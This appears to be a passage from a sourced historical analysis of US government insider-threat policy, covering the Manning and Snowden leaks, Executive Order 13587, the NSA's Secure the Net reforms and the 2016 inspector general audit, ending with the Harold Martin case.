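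### The State Department takes back its cables

In late November 2010, as WikiLeaks announced that it would publish the cables, the State Department cut off SIPRNet's access to Net-Centric Diplomacy, the portal from which Manning had copied them. It also closed its classified websites to SIPRNet users, according to the White House's *U.S. Government Mitigation Efforts in Light of the Recent Unlawful Disclosure* (2010). The portal stayed open on JWICS, which had fewer users.

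Kennedy (2011), in *Statement of Ambassador Patrick Kennedy*, insisted that the State Department was sharing as much as ever. It still sent cables automatically to more than 65 agencies, based on the needs each had listed in a profile. He told the senators that State had put about 250,000 cables on the portal and sent 2.4 million through other channels over the same period.

Those figures show that the portal carried a small part of the traffic, but they do not measure what its users lost. A profile delivers cables on subjects an agency has requested in advance. With a search, an analyst can find a cable that nobody thought to send, which was much of the reason for sharing databases after 2001. People with a Secret clearance and no JWICS account lost that search. Nobody from the units that had used the portal testified at the hearing.

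Gates evidently thought it was small. He said that access had gone "too wide", and that a young officer at a forward post in Afghanistan had no reason to get cables about the START nuclear arms talks with Russia. That is a good argument against opening every cable to everyone. But Manning's officer had sent the analysts a link to the portal so that they would use it, so some cables must have been useful in Baghdad.

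In March 2011, Kennedy said the State Department was still exploring a compromise: a new website where cleared people could search for cables and see subject lines and similar details, but not the text. Anyone who found a relevant cable would then request it through their own agency. This would preserve most of the benefit of searching and make bulk copying much harder, because users could not get the full texts from a single database.

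He refused to have State decide which individuals at other agencies should read a given cable, saying it could not know what Private Smith or Lieutenant Jones needed. This is reasonable, but leaving that decision to other agencies had already produced a portal open to everyone on SIPRNet. Until the Defense Department could match people's roles to the data they needed, closing the portal was the surest protection State had. emptywheel put almost none of the blame for the leak on State, which seems generous given that State's staff had read the portal's logs only about once a quarter.

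There is less evidence of the wider retreat from sharing that many people feared. James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, had predicted a "very chilling effect". When Lieberman asked the witnesses for examples beyond the cable portal, none named another system that had closed. Stone said the main effect was that people worried more about whether others would protect what they shared. The Markle Task Force, an outside group that had long advised on information sharing, told the committee that the leak was no reason to share less. The officials had a motive to be reassuring, since two of the three senators questioning them, Lieberman and Collins, had written the 2004 act that promoted sharing.

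### Executive Order 13587 and the minimum standards

The White House's budget office told every agency that handled classified information to check whether its users had more access than they needed and to restrict removable media. An interagency committee then designed a permanent structure, which President Obama established on 7 October 2011 by signing *Executive Order 13587* (Federal Register, 2011).

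The order covers every agency that operates or uses a classified network, and contractors who work on those networks. Each agency must appoint a senior official to oversee how it shares and protects classified information, and must run a programme to detect and prevent insider threats. It must also assess its own compliance every year and give outside assessors the information they need. The order created the Insider Threat Task Force, led by the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, and gave it one year to issue minimum standards that would bind the whole executive branch. The task force also helps agencies build their programmes, according to ODNI's *National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF)*.

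A separate clause made the Secretary of Defense and the director of the NSA jointly responsible for technical standards and for independent assessments of how well agencies followed them. Eight months later, Snowden installed the faulty patch on the NSA's own networks.

The order did not ban any device or limit what administrators could do. Its duties depended on available funding, and the new bodies had to consult an agency's head before examining its systems. The White House fact sheet *Safeguarding the U.S. Government's Classified Information and Networks*, issued the same day, claimed significant progress on removable media and said that agencies had reduced the number of people permitted to use it. It reported only that planning had begun for auditing across the government's networks.

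The task force's standards came out on 21 November 2012, about six weeks late, with the White House's *National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards* (2012). The full text is in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011), a collection that includes later material. Agencies had to:

- monitor what users did on all classified networks, either themselves or through another agency;
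- give insider-threat staff access to security, personnel and network records, including disciplinary files, print logs and misuse of removable media;
- train cleared employees within 30 days of their starting work or gaining access, and every year afterwards;
- have those employees sign an agreement accepting that the agency might monitor them.

The second requirement addresses a clear failure in Manning's case. Her supervisors knew about her outbursts and State Department servers recorded her downloads, but nobody had both pieces of information. The standards set no separate rules for systems administrators and did not require two-person control over transfers.

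### What was in force by mid-2012

The table sorts the measures by the stage of a leak they mainly addressed: reaching the data, gathering it or removing it. Several entries are plans from March 2011 that the department may not have carried out.

| Measure | Stage | Position by mid-2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the cable portal to SIPRNet | Reaching | Done in November 2010 |
| Smart cards for SIPRNet users | Reaching | Completion planned for the end of 2012 |
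| Audit Extraction Module | Gathering | Pilot planned for summer 2011 |
| Minimum standards on monitoring | Gathering | Not yet issued |
| Ban on writing, enforced mostly by HBSS | Carrying out | In force on about 88 percent of SIPRNet machines by March 2011 |
| Kiosks with two-person control | Carrying out | In use for at least some exempt machines by March 2011 |

The department had done most to control the last stage of a leak, writing data to discs and drives, and least to control the gathering of that data. Someone who copied another large SIPRNet database in 2011 might well have gone unnoticed until they tried to write it to a disc.

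There is much less evidence that these measures applied at the NSA. The agency belongs to the Defense Department, and in December 2010 the White House described removable-media controls across the department's classified networks. But Cyber Command's order named SIPRNet, and Takai and Ferguson's percentages cover only SIPRNet, so they are weak evidence about machines on NSANet. The White House also announced in 2010 that the intelligence agencies would monitor users on all their classified systems. Stone's written testimony, which emptywheel quoted, gave a target of issuing digital credentials to intelligence staff in the last three months of 2011. Neither document shows that the NSA had finished either task.

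In mid-2012 the NSA had a presidential order to run an insider-threat programme, but the government had not yet issued the standards that defined one. Once it did, agencies had 180 days to set up their programmes, or until 20 May 2013 counting from the day of release. Companies that supplied contractors waited longer for their own rules. DCSA's *Information on Pending Insider-Threat Program Requirements for Industry*, written after the standards came out, described those rules as still pending.

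## 2012–2013: Snowden collects files from NSA networks and JWICS

On 12 July 2012, four months before the White House issued its minimum standards on insider threats, Edward Snowden began copying documents in bulk from the NSA's networks. He worked in Hawaii as a systems administrator for Dell, an NSA contractor. Over the next ten months he collected files from NSANet and JWICS, carried them home and arranged to give them to journalists. Nothing in the public record suggests that the NSA noticed before the first newspaper story appeared on 5 June 2013.

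Snowden has never stood trial, so no court has tested the evidence. The fullest official account is the review that the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence finished in September 2016. The committee published a short summary that month and a heavily redacted version of the full review in December. Its staff avoided anyone who might testify against Snowden, and interviewed neither him nor his colleagues. They relied on officials who had read reports of interviews with those colleagues, so what the review attributes to co-workers is third-hand. Snowden gave his own version in his memoir, *Permanent Record* (2019). Electrospaces, a signals intelligence blog that is critical of him, compares the two accounts in its *Review of Snowden's book Permanent Record* (2019).

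Barton Gellman, who received documents from Snowden and reported on them for the *Washington Post*, listed several of the committee's mistakes in The Century Foundation's *House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report*. The committee's summary denied that Snowden had ever earned a high-school equivalency diploma, but Gellman had seen the Maryland record of his passing the test with 3,550 points, when he needed 2,250. The summary also attributed his discharge from Army training to shin splints, while the Army papers Gellman examined recorded stress fractures in both shins. The December version acknowledges contrary evidence about the diploma, but only in a footnote. Gellman also has a stake in the matter, as he acknowledges, and his corrections mostly concern Snowden's life story. The committee is probably more reliable on what happened inside the NSA's networks, because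 it had the agency's own forensic papers.

### A warning that stayed at the CIA

Snowden joined the CIA in 2006 as a communications technician and went to Geneva the next year. His supervisor there recorded six counselling sessions about his behaviour between October 2007 and April 2008. The CIA also recalled him for "professional consultations" after he tampered with its performance-review software. According to Gellman, Snowden had found a security hole in the software, reported it, and demonstrated it with his supervisor's permission by changing how his review looked on the screen.

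In early 2009, while still at the CIA, Snowden applied to Perot Systems, an NSA contractor that Dell bought later that year. On 31 March the NSA's security staff looked him up in Scattered Castles, the clearance database that the intelligence agencies share. They found nothing against him and approved him eight days later. Three weeks after the NSA's check, the CIA added an entry to his record, which is blacked out in the committee's review. The database should have alerted the NSA to the change but did not. According to a footnote, the alerting function has since been repaired. The committee could not tell whether the NSA would have treated Snowden differently if it had known about the entry.

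The CIA took the entry seriously enough to refuse Snowden access to its information when Dell tried to move him to a job supporting the agency in September 2010. Dell put him on leave for three months until it found him work that needed no clearance. In early 2012 it placed him with the NSA in Hawaii, although it had reason to know that the CIA had turned him away.

A routine background reinvestigation of Snowden could also have revealed the CIA's concerns, but the company that carried it out reported nothing adverse when it finished in May 2011. It had not tried to confirm his CIA employment or speak to his supervisors there, nor had it checked a security violation that he had reported himself. Its only character references were his mother and his girlfriend. Unlike Manning's supervisors, who failed to report what they saw, Snowden's supervisors at the CIA had recorded their concerns, but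 the NSA never received them.

### The job in Hawaii

Most of the NSA's staff in Hawaii had moved to a new building by the time Snowden arrived in March 2012, but he and other technical workers were based in the Kunia tunnel, an underground complex from the Second World War. Part of his job was to move large numbers of files between servers running SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software.

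The job also brought him documents he was not authorised to read. The most important was a draft report on STELLARWIND, the warrantless surveillance programme that President George W. Bush began after the 2001 attacks. By Snowden's account, only a few dozen people were allowed to see it, but someone in the office of the NSA's inspector general had left a copy on a less secure system. Software scanned that system for classification labels that did not belong there. It alerted Snowden, as an administrator, to remove the file, and he read it first.

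Snowden wrote in his memoir that technologists like him had access "grossly out of proportion to their formal authority" and could learn more than the agencies intended them to know. Sundarram reproduces the passage in *Permanent Record*, a page of extracts from the memoir.

Snowden has given more than one explanation of when he decided to act. In an October 2013 interview with the *New York Times*, summarized in WILL's *Snowden Says He Ditched Classified Docs, Before Fleeing To Russia*, he cited a classified 2009 inspector general's report. A few months later he told a German broadcaster that his "breaking point" was the March 2013 testimony of James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence. Clapper had told senators that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. The committee pointed out that the mass downloads had started eight months before this testimony.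 The testimony may have strengthened Snowden's resolve, but he had already contacted the journalist Glenn Greenwald by December 2012, and e-mails published by Lee (2014) show him trying to reach the film-maker Laura Poitras on 12 January 2013.

The committee hinted that Snowden was motivated by a grievance. After the server crash of June 2012, an NSA manager sent the administrators a sarcastic e-mail asking who had installed the faulty patch. Snowden replied to everyone, copied in an executive several levels above the manager, and received a sharp rebuke. He apologized the following Monday and began the downloads seventeen days later. The timing suggests a connection, but the two events could easily be unrelated. Snowden wrote in his memoir that he was trying to confirm suspicions about mass surveillance he had formed in Japan in 2009, and that he read the documents before he thought of copying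 them.

### Scrapers and borrowed credentials

Snowden first used wget, as Manning had, and a similar tool called DownThemAll. Manning had to bring wget in on a disc, but at the NSA both programs were already on the classified networks for administrators to use. Snowden sometimes wrote short scripts to produce the lists of addresses that the tools needed. If an internal site numbered its pages, a script could count upwards so that the tools collected every one. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence judged that none of this required advanced skills. The tools collected whatever was on the NSA's internal pages and other agencies' classified web pages. The committee added that neither tool picked out material about privacy or civil liberties.

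Snowden's account of the same months centres on a system he called Heartbeat. Each NSA site posted news and documents on internal bulletin boards, and he had been hoarding what interested him. He then got his boss's approval for an automated board that would constantly search for new documents on NSANet, JWICS and the networks of the CIA and FBI. The system copied whole documents as well as their titles, so that the Hawaii site would still have them if it lost its cable to headquarters. He wrote that nearly everything he later gave to journalists "came to me through Heartbeat".

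These accounts are compatible. Heartbeat needed a way to fetch pages, and Snowden said in a 2019 video appearance that he "wrote some scrapers". As Electrospaces noted, two passages straight after the review's description of the scraping are blacked out, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee knew of an approved programme. If Snowden's version is accurate, his manager had authorized a system that collected other agencies' documents in one place, and anyone who asked about the downloads would have received a true and satisfactory answer.

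He had no such cover for some of what he did next. The committee says he used his administrator's privileges to search other employees' personal network drives and copied what he found useful. The review redacts the number of people affected. Some of them were involved in filling a job he had applied for, and he searched their drives for files about hiring and promotion.

The committee also says that he asked several co-workers for their security credentials to open material that they could access and he could not, and the summary describes his means as "misleading". Reuters reported in November 2013 that as many as 25 colleagues might have given him their passwords. Snowden denied it in an online chat two months later: "I never stole any passwords, nor did I trick an army of co-workers." His wording does not rule out getting a few passwords by asking for them. One of the co-workers later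 lost his clearance and resigned, which gives the committee's version some support. According to Electrospaces, the memoir does not address the accusation.

### Why nobody stopped the copying

At first, Snowden saved the files to his own network drive. In 2012 another administrator noticed that the drive held far more than most people's and asked him what he was doing. Part of his reply is redacted in the review, but he described a task that fitted his duties, and his colleague seems not to have pursued the matter.

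In his memoir, Snowden describes a complaint about his storage quota, possibly the same one. He responded by offering to share his collection with his colleagues, which gave him a reason to collect from more and more sources. He called this "the perfect cover". The one recorded challenge to his hoarding may therefore have led to the project that made it official.

The NSA also had alerts for abnormal network traffic, but the committee found that Snowden's copying triggered none of them because his job included moving large amounts of data between servers. In Manning's case, by contrast, nobody was checking the logs for unusual volumes.

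This kind of alert can only compare a user's traffic with a baseline. If the baseline is other employees' traffic, an administrator will trigger the alert every working day and people will learn to ignore it. If the baseline is what his own job normally involves, he can hide a theft among his legitimate transfers, provided the theft isn't much bigger than they are. Distinguishing theft from legitimate transfers requires other facts, such as which files he copied, where they ended up and whether anyone had asked for the transfer. A footnote in the review makes roughly this distinction, noting that Snowden was authorized to move large quantities of data around the network but not to take data off it.

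### Thin clients, thick clients and "thin-on-thick"

To remove the files, Snowden needed a computer that the NSA controlled less closely. The agency was replacing its desktops, and the way it did so in Hawaii gave him one.

An ordinary desktop computer, which network engineers call a thick client, has its own processor, memory and hard drive. A thin client supplies the display and keyboard, while the user's virtual desktop runs on a server and stores its files there. Thin clients make it easier to apply the same security rules to everyone. NSA Hawaii was moving from thick clients to thin ones in 2012, but it had recently bought many ordinary desktops. To save money, it left them on people's desks and used them to access the virtual desktops. The committee calls this arrangement "thin-on-thick".

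Snowden requested a thin-on-thick machine in late August 2012, about six weeks after the downloads began. He needed no special approval because such machines were common in the building.

The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence describes the set-up as a loophole but has published only part of the reason. Snowden knew that the NSA's networks recorded every action a user took on a thick client while it was connected to them. He also knew something about the auditing controls, but the published text breaks off there, and his next steps are redacted. The unredacted part shows that a thin-on-thick user had a complete computer with its own hard drive at his desk, although the new system was meant to run everything on servers. The committee found no evidence that the NSA had been aware of this weakness.

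Snowden gives a different account in his memoir. He wrote that he found an old Dell computer in a forgotten corner and, on the pretext of testing compatibility, used it to search and sort the files away from the monitored machines. According to Electrospaces, this was probably the thin-on-thick desktop. That seems likely, although the committee says he requested a machine and he says he found one. He then copied the files to small memory cards, which had so little metal that they were unlikely to set off a detector, and took them past the guards in a sock, in his cheek or at the bottom of a pocket. Filling a card could take eight hours, and he had to repeat the process many times. At home he moved everything to a single encrypted drive.

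The committee's published text does not confirm or contradict the story about the cards. If it is true, Snowden had the same advantage over the guards as Manning. Guards can look for objects, but they do not search every employee's mouth, and a card the size of a fingernail is much easier to hide than a disc.

### A new job and the old desk

Snowden spent the autumn of 2012 trying to become a direct employee of the NSA. In September he took a test for Tailored Access Operations, the group that breaks into foreign computer networks. The committee says he passed because he had found the questions and answers among the files he had already taken. Gellman doubted this, because he thought the claim rested on an unsupported remark by an executive at Booz Allen Hamilton, a government contractor, and he could not see why an experienced engineer would need to cheat on an exam for new recruits. When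 the full review appeared, its footnote instead cited the NSA's deputy director, but only as quoted in a magazine. The group offered Snowden a post at about $70,000 a year. He believed he should have had a grade paying nearly $120,000, and he did not take the post.

In late March 2013 Snowden joined Booz Allen Hamilton as an analyst at the NSA's Threat Operations Center, which helps defend military networks against foreign hackers. He told the *South China Morning Post* that he had wanted the job because it gave him access to lists of machines the NSA had hacked. In his memoir he wrote that he wanted to see how analysts used the agency's surveillance tools. The two reasons overlap, and the job did widen his access. According to Electrospaces, it gave him material that included some 22,000 reports containing roughly 160,000 intercepted e-mails and instant messages, which he passed to Gellman.

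His new desk had no thin-on-thick machine. According to the committee, he returned after hours to his old desk, in another NSA building twenty minutes' drive away, to remove the documents he was collecting, although he no longer had any work there. His change of employer and duties had given him access to more material, and he could evidently still enter the old building and use the computer there.

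### How the NSA found out

On 10 May 2013, according to a *Harper's Magazine* article that Electrospaces cites, Snowden mailed encrypted copies of the files to several people, including Jessica Bruder, a writer in New York. Five days later he told his supervisor that he needed two weeks' unpaid leave on the mainland for medical reasons. He had previously told the supervisor that he had epilepsy. He then flew to Hong Kong, where he met Greenwald and Poitras at the start of June.

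His leave ended on Friday 31 May. Booz Allen began looking for him on Monday 3 June and reported him to the NSA's security office on Wednesday 5 June. *The Guardian* published Greenwald's first story the same day, and Snowden identified himself as the source on 9 June. His absence and the news stories alerted the agency almost eleven months after the downloads began. Its own monitoring had found nothing. If he had returned to work that Monday and kept quiet, the stories would still have started a search, which might not have taken long. He wrote that a list of the employees who could have opened all those documents would probably have contained only his name.

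### What the 1.5 million figure counts

The committee says that Snowden removed more than 1.5 million documents. The Intercept's *House Intel Panel Blasts Snowden in New Report* (2016) described this as likely to be among the committee's most controversial claims. Other published figures are far lower, though the figures do not all measure the same thing.

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| About 1.5 million | Documents that the intelligence agencies assess he removed from NSANet and JWICS |
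| 374,000 | Blank documents he downloaded from an Army message system, which the committee leaves out of its total |
| "Much more than 58,000" | Files in the first of three parts of the archive that *The Guardian* had, according to its New York editor |
| Under 1,500 | Files that news organizations had published or cited by August 2016, from the committee's "less than one-tenth of one percent" |

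The *Guardian* figure comes from Cryptome (2014), a website that archives leaked documents. Its editor gave no numbers for the other two parts. Cryptome also recorded an earlier Defense Department claim of 1.7 million files. Greenwald wrote only of "thousands" of Top Secret documents in a book extract on the website of his publisher, Macmillan. The publication figure is now out of date. Electrospaces (2019) counted 2,148 issues of a single internal NSA newsletter that The Intercept had released by May 2019.

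Gellman objects that the agencies never knew how many documents Snowden took. He quoted Michael Flynn, then head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, as saying "we assume that he took" everything he could reach. Keith Alexander, the NSA's director at the time, had said the agency could count only what Snowden touched and might have downloaded. Even the House Intelligence Committee's press release on the December version called the figure "estimated", although the review mostly states it as fact.

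The committee may have had better evidence by 2016 than Flynn and Alexander had when they spoke. The review cites an NSA paper on the subject, and the agencies sorted the documents into three groups by how likely they were to have left Snowden's hands. The first was what the media had published, the second was what forensic analysis suggested he would have collected along with it, and the description of the third is blacked out. Because the agencies' method is also unpublished, 1.5 million is best read as a high estimate of how much he copied, which doesn't establish how much he gave away. By his own account, he discarded what was irrelevant and what he considered legitimate secrets before he handed anything over, so he could have scraped over a million documents and delivered a small part of them.

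Army investigators could examine Manning's workstations, her memory card and what WikiLeaks published, and they arrived at fairly exact numbers. The NSA could not recover Snowden's collection and had to use its own records to work out what he had taken. Given this uncertainty, the Defense Department decided to review all 1.5 million documents as if an adversary might have them, while the intelligence agencies assessed only a small subset. The committee reported that the government had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on repairing the damage and would eventually spend billions.

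The committee says most of the documents concerned military and intelligence programmes and had nothing to do with Americans' privacy. We would expect this from tools that collected everything. It is a fair criticism of how Snowden gathered the files, but it is less useful for judging what he chose to release.

It is also unclear whether any foreign government got the files. Snowden told the *New York Times* that he had given all of them to journalists in Hong Kong and took none to Russia. The committee says that he has been in contact with Russian intelligence since he arrived in Moscow, and it cites a Russian politician's statement that he "did share intelligence". Snowden denied any such contact. He said, as reported in *The Intercept*, that NPR cut off the recording before the politician could add that he was speculating. The passages in the committee's report that might settle this are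 blacked out.

### Could he have complained lawfully?

The committee concluded that Snowden was not legally a whistleblower, because he took classified information to the press without using any of the procedures for reporting wrongdoing. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 allowed contractors as well as employees to bring classified concerns to the congressional intelligence committees, and he could also have gone to an inspector general.

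Snowden says that he did raise his concerns. In March 2014 he told the European Parliament that he had reported problematic programmes to "more than ten distinct officials". The committee asked the NSA for evidence and found none. It identified two contacts with the offices that dealt with legal questions:

- In June 2012 he visited a training officer in the NSA's compliance office, upset at having failed a course on Section 702, the law that permits surveillance of foreigners abroad. He thought the test was rigged.
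- In April 2013 he e-mailed the general counsel's office to ask whether its training wrongly gave executive orders the same rank as statutes. A lawyer confirmed that an order cannot override a statute, and he did not write back.

For some time the NSA had acknowledged only the e-mail, a position that Truthdig's *Declassified Documents Confirm That Edward Snowden Tried to Tell the NSA* calls the "single email" story. VICE News' *Snowden Tried to Tell NSA About His Concerns* then reported on hundreds of internal papers obtained through a lawsuit. They showed that Snowden had also spoken face to face with one of the people who handled the response, and that a senior official had apologized to the NSA's director for leaving out details. The agency had plainly given an incomplete account, but the fuller record concerns questions about training courses and falls far short of showing that Snowden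 told ten officials a programme was illegal.

Snowden's colleagues gave differing accounts of his views on surveillance. A co-worker in Japan recalled him arguing that the government had overreached, while another in Hawaii said Snowden had no qualms about the legality of the NSA's work. He may have changed his mind, or he may have stopped confiding in people once he was copying their files.

Whether Snowden would have been protected from retaliation is also disputed. He argued that as a contractor he had no protection, and Gellman wrote that the *Washington Post* had examined the claim that he did and found it largely incorrect. The committee conceded that the 1998 act does not expressly forbid reprisals. It relied instead on a Defense Department regulation that directed senior leaders to prevent adverse action against anyone, including contractors, who reported "questionable activities",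 and on a law protecting contractors who disclosed violations related to a defence contract. As the committee partly admitted, that law did not fit his case well, because his objections had nothing to do with the contract. Congress later amended the law to exclude people working for the intelligence agencies, effective July 2013.

Protection from dismissal would not have met Snowden's main objection. He objected to programmes that the agency's leaders ran as policy, not to a rogue official whom an inspector general could discipline. He also wrote that several members of Congress had known Clapper's answer was untrue and had not corrected it. Someone in that position can report through every channel and reach only people who already know. The committee is right that he could have tried the official channels, and there is little sign that he did. It is much less clear that trying would have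 changed anything or kept the documents inside the NSA.

### His legal position

Snowden faces federal charges in the Eastern District of Virginia, including some under the Espionage Act. He left Hong Kong on 23 June 2013 and, by his account, was on his way to Ecuador when the United States revoked his passport and stranded him in Moscow. Russia granted him asylum that August and citizenship in 2022.

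Snowden has said he would come home for trial if he could argue that his disclosures served the public interest. The Intercept noted that the Espionage Act does not permit that defence. Emptywheel's *Snowden Needs a Better Public Interest Defense, Part I* (2019) argued that his memoir, *Permanent Record*, falls far short of the case he would have to make even if a court allowed the defence. The World Socialist Web Site (2019) reported that the Justice Department sued Snowden and his publisher on the day the memoir came out, seeking to keep the proceeds from him because he had not submitted the manuscript to the CIA and NSA for review. A federal judge ruled for the government that December.

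## 2013–2020: NSA's repairs, and further losses at NSA and the CIA

On 17 June 2013, eight days after Snowden identified himself, the White House asked Lonny Anderson, the NSA's chief information officer, whether the agency had another Snowden. He answered that he didn't know. *NSA Implementing Fix To Prevent Snowden-Like Security Breach* (Welna, 2014) quoted Anderson as saying he learned "within seconds" that this was the wrong answer. Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, told him to lock the place down.

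That month the NSA began a repair programme called Secure the Net, which grew to about 40 projects. Most of their descriptions are redacted in the published text. The known projects include two-person control over server rooms and over transfers to removable media, stronger login checks for administrators, software to monitor privileged users, and cuts in the number of privileged users and data transfer agents. The agency also wanted to move towards continuous evaluation, which means checking cleared staff for new warning signs all the time instead of every few years.

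### Two-person control and fewer administrators

Alexander told the House Intelligence Committee on 18 June that he was working on a two-person rule for systems administrators and a way to block people from taking information out. He called administrators a very difficult problem. They help run the network and set up its auditing, so the agency relied on people like Snowden to maintain some of the systems that might have caught him. Alexander said there were about 1,000 administrators, and The Washington Times (2013) reported that most were contractors.

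In August he announced that the NSA would cut that number by about 90 percent, though he admitted, according to The Fiscal Times, that this was happening "not fast enough". He argued, in remarks quoted by The Washington Times, that the agency had people transferring data and securing networks when machines would probably do both better, and that a cloud system could take over the work. Fewer administrators would mean fewer people able to repeat what Snowden did. But the automated system would still need people to run it, and each of the hundred or so who remained might well have access to more than any of the original thousand did.

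Some NSA computers still had USB ports that accepted thumb drives when the leaks began, according to NPR's *Officials* (2013). That was almost five years after Strategic Command first banned flash drives. By September 2013 Anderson had moved all such ports into areas under two-person control. The agency was also tagging sensitive documents so that only people with an approved need could open them and supervisors could see what those people did next. Officials told NPR that the leaked documents had been in a file-sharing area open to anyone with the right Top Secret clearance. Anderson said the area still existed but that nobody could now do there what Snowden had done.

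Under the NSA's two-person control, an administrator would have to enter a server room with a colleague, get the key to an equipment rack from someone else, and call another person before changing the operating software. Involving several people makes it harder to get around the control with one careless or friendly partner. Anderson told Welna that having colleagues sit and watch each other would "bring the agency to its knees". In July 2014 he said the agency was "not completely there yet". The size of the job explains some of the delay. *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, by Schneier, quotes a press report that put the number of sites to fix at about 15,000.

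### Would the changes have stopped Snowden?

The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence thought so, or nearly. Its 2016 review named three "relatively simple changes" that would have dramatically reduced what he could remove or stopped him altogether:

- software to detect the malicious use of scraping tools such as wget;
- physically disabling removable media on the workstations of staff with no work reason to use them;
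- two-person control over transfers to removable media.

Detecting wget looks like the weakest of these. Snowden's fellow administrators had the program for legitimate work, so an alarm for every use would also have flagged them. A detector for known tools could also miss the scrapers he said he wrote. An alarm for bulk copying from other agencies' websites might have worked better, since few administrators in Hawaii probably needed to do that.

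Disabling removable media would have helped only if the NSA had decided that Snowden had no work reason to use it, and administrators are the people most likely to get an exception. Still, there is decent evidence that losing a way to remove documents slowed him down. After he changed jobs in 2013, he had to go back to his old desk to take them. If the NSA had disabled removable media there too, he would have had to look for another machine, so the NSA would have had to include computers that nobody was using.

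Two-person control over transfers is a much more convincing repair. Colleagues may have lent Snowden their passwords, but lending a password takes a moment and raises fewer questions than the hours of copying he described for each memory card. The new rules for server rooms would have mattered less, because he could gather the files over the network and there is no evidence in the published account that he entered a server room.

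The committee's staff had read the passages on how Snowden got the files out, which remain redacted, so they could judge this better than outsiders. I would accept "dramatically reduced" on that basis, but "stopped him altogether" overstates what the three measures could do. Greenwald's first story was about a single court order on Verizon's phone records. Someone who wants to expose one programme needs very few pages and could print them, since none of the three measures applies to printers.

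Better monitoring might also have caught him. Richard Ledgett, who led the NSA's response to the leaks, told Reuters in December 2013 that the agency had been ahead of others in installing insider-threat software but had not finished when Snowden was copying documents. According to Voice of America's report of the interview, the software might have stopped him. Bill Binney, a former NSA technical director, told Welna that a keystroke-monitoring program he had proposed in the early 1990s would have identified Snowden "right away". He said the agency had rejected it because analysts didn't want to be watched. Anderson disagreed. Moving documents was Snowden's job, so it is hard to believe the program would have identified him that quickly, although a good record of his activity would also have shown him searching colleagues' personal drives.

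### What inspectors found in 2016

*NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (29 August 2016) was the Department of Defense Inspector General's response to Congress's request for an independent check. Alexander's successor had wanted every project finished by June 2015, and that month the NSA told the congressional intelligence committees that it had completed 34 of 40. The inspectors chose seven projects they considered especially important to insider risk and tested them at NSA headquarters, NSA Texas, the Utah Data Center and a laboratory at North Carolina State University.

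| Project | What the inspectors concluded |
|---|---|
| New model for system administration, with tiers of access | Done |
| Count administrators and remove privileges they don't need | Done |
| Two-person access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly done; unlocked racks at three of the four sites |
| Two-stage authentication for administrators | Partly done; some high-risk administrators left out |
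| Technology to oversee privileged users | Not effectively done |
| Fewer privileged users | Not done; the number kept rising |
| Fewer data transfer agents | Not done; the number kept rising |

Two-stage authentication requires an administrator to prove their identity in at least two separate ways, so a borrowed password is no longer enough. This matters because Snowden allegedly used co-workers' credentials. NSA officials admitted that they had followed no formal process in choosing which second-tier administrators to include first.

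At data centres in Texas, Utah and North Carolina, the inspectors found equipment racks and other sensitive equipment unlocked, and the NSA had no guidance on who should manage the keys. So two people might enter a room together, as the rule required, but either of them could then open the unlocked equipment inside.

The findings on headcount are the most damaging. Before Secure the Net, the NSA did not know how many people had privileged access. The figure it gave the Director of National Intelligence's office in June 2013 came from a hand-kept spreadsheet that it could no longer produce. Its list of data transfer agents, the people authorized to remove files, had become corrupted in the months before the breach, so the agency had no reliable record of who they were while Snowden was removing files.

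In the summer of 2013, the NSA took privileges away from a group of users and made them reapply by e-mail. In January 2014 it required everyone who wanted to be a data transfer agent to submit a new request. By March it had received fewer requests than its unsupported estimate of the previous number of agents. It counted the difference as a reduction and declared the project complete. The number of agents then rose through March 2015. All the totals are redacted, so we can't tell how large the increase was.

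The agency's deputy chief information officer said in partial defence that the aim had been to identify and vet every transfer agent, whatever the project's title said. Vetting them has some value even if their number rises, but it is not what the NSA had reported. Marcy Wheeler, quoted by Schneier in *NSA Insider Security Post-Snowden*, stressed that these two projects dealt with the people who had the kind of access Snowden had. The findings also cast doubt on Alexander's promise to cut systems administrators by 90 percent. The released text does not test that promise directly, and systems administrators are only some of the privileged users, but a cut that large would be hard to reconcile with a rising total of privileged users.

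According to the Department of Defense Inspector General, the underlying problem was that the NSA had no overall plan and no way of measuring completion. The NSA assessed the risks to its systems in April 2016, after most of the work was supposed to be over. Officials declared some projects finished before writing the internal reports on them.

Gregory Smithberger, by then the NSA's chief information officer, called the progress "a good news story". He wrote that the agency had significantly reduced its risk by layering many defences on a vast network while continuing its intelligence work, and that no measure could remove the threat entirely. He agreed with every recommendation but did not commit to extending two-stage authentication and automated monitoring to all system and network administrators. He also objected to a sentence saying the NSA had cared more about acting than about assessing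 risks. He preferred to call the approach tactical and reactionary, given the urgency. The inspectors accepted that description but kept their sentence.

I have some sympathy for Smithberger here. The NSA had to act quickly in June 2013, and Government Executive (2017) noted that the auditors acknowledged real improvements. Still, I think three years was too long to leave a rack unlocked.

Congress had meanwhile told the NSA to apply a two-person rule to its top tier of administrators and some of the second tier. It also asked the Director of National Intelligence to have Scattered Castles, the shared clearance database, show warnings as close to real time as possible. This request addressed the gap that had kept the CIA's concerns about Snowden from reaching the NSA. Congress also required the NSA to plan to finish its network improvements by the end of 2018.

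### Harold Martin's twenty years

In July 2014, Anderson told Welna that he now had a better answer for the White House: "I can tell you today, we don't have another Snowden." According to federal prosecutors, Harold Martin had by then been taking classified material home for about eighteen years.

Martin worked for several contractors, including Booz Allen Hamilton, and held posts at the NSA and other agencies. The FBI searched his house in Maryland on 27 August 2016, two days before the date on the inspector general's report. Agents found stacks of paper and about 50 terabytes of digital storage in the house, a shed and his car. The government never publicly established how much of the digital material was classified. He pleaded guilty in 2019 to one count of unlawfully keeping national defence information, and a judge sentenced him to nine years. His lawyers described him as a compulsive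 hoarder, and prosecutors did not show that he had given any of the material to anyone.

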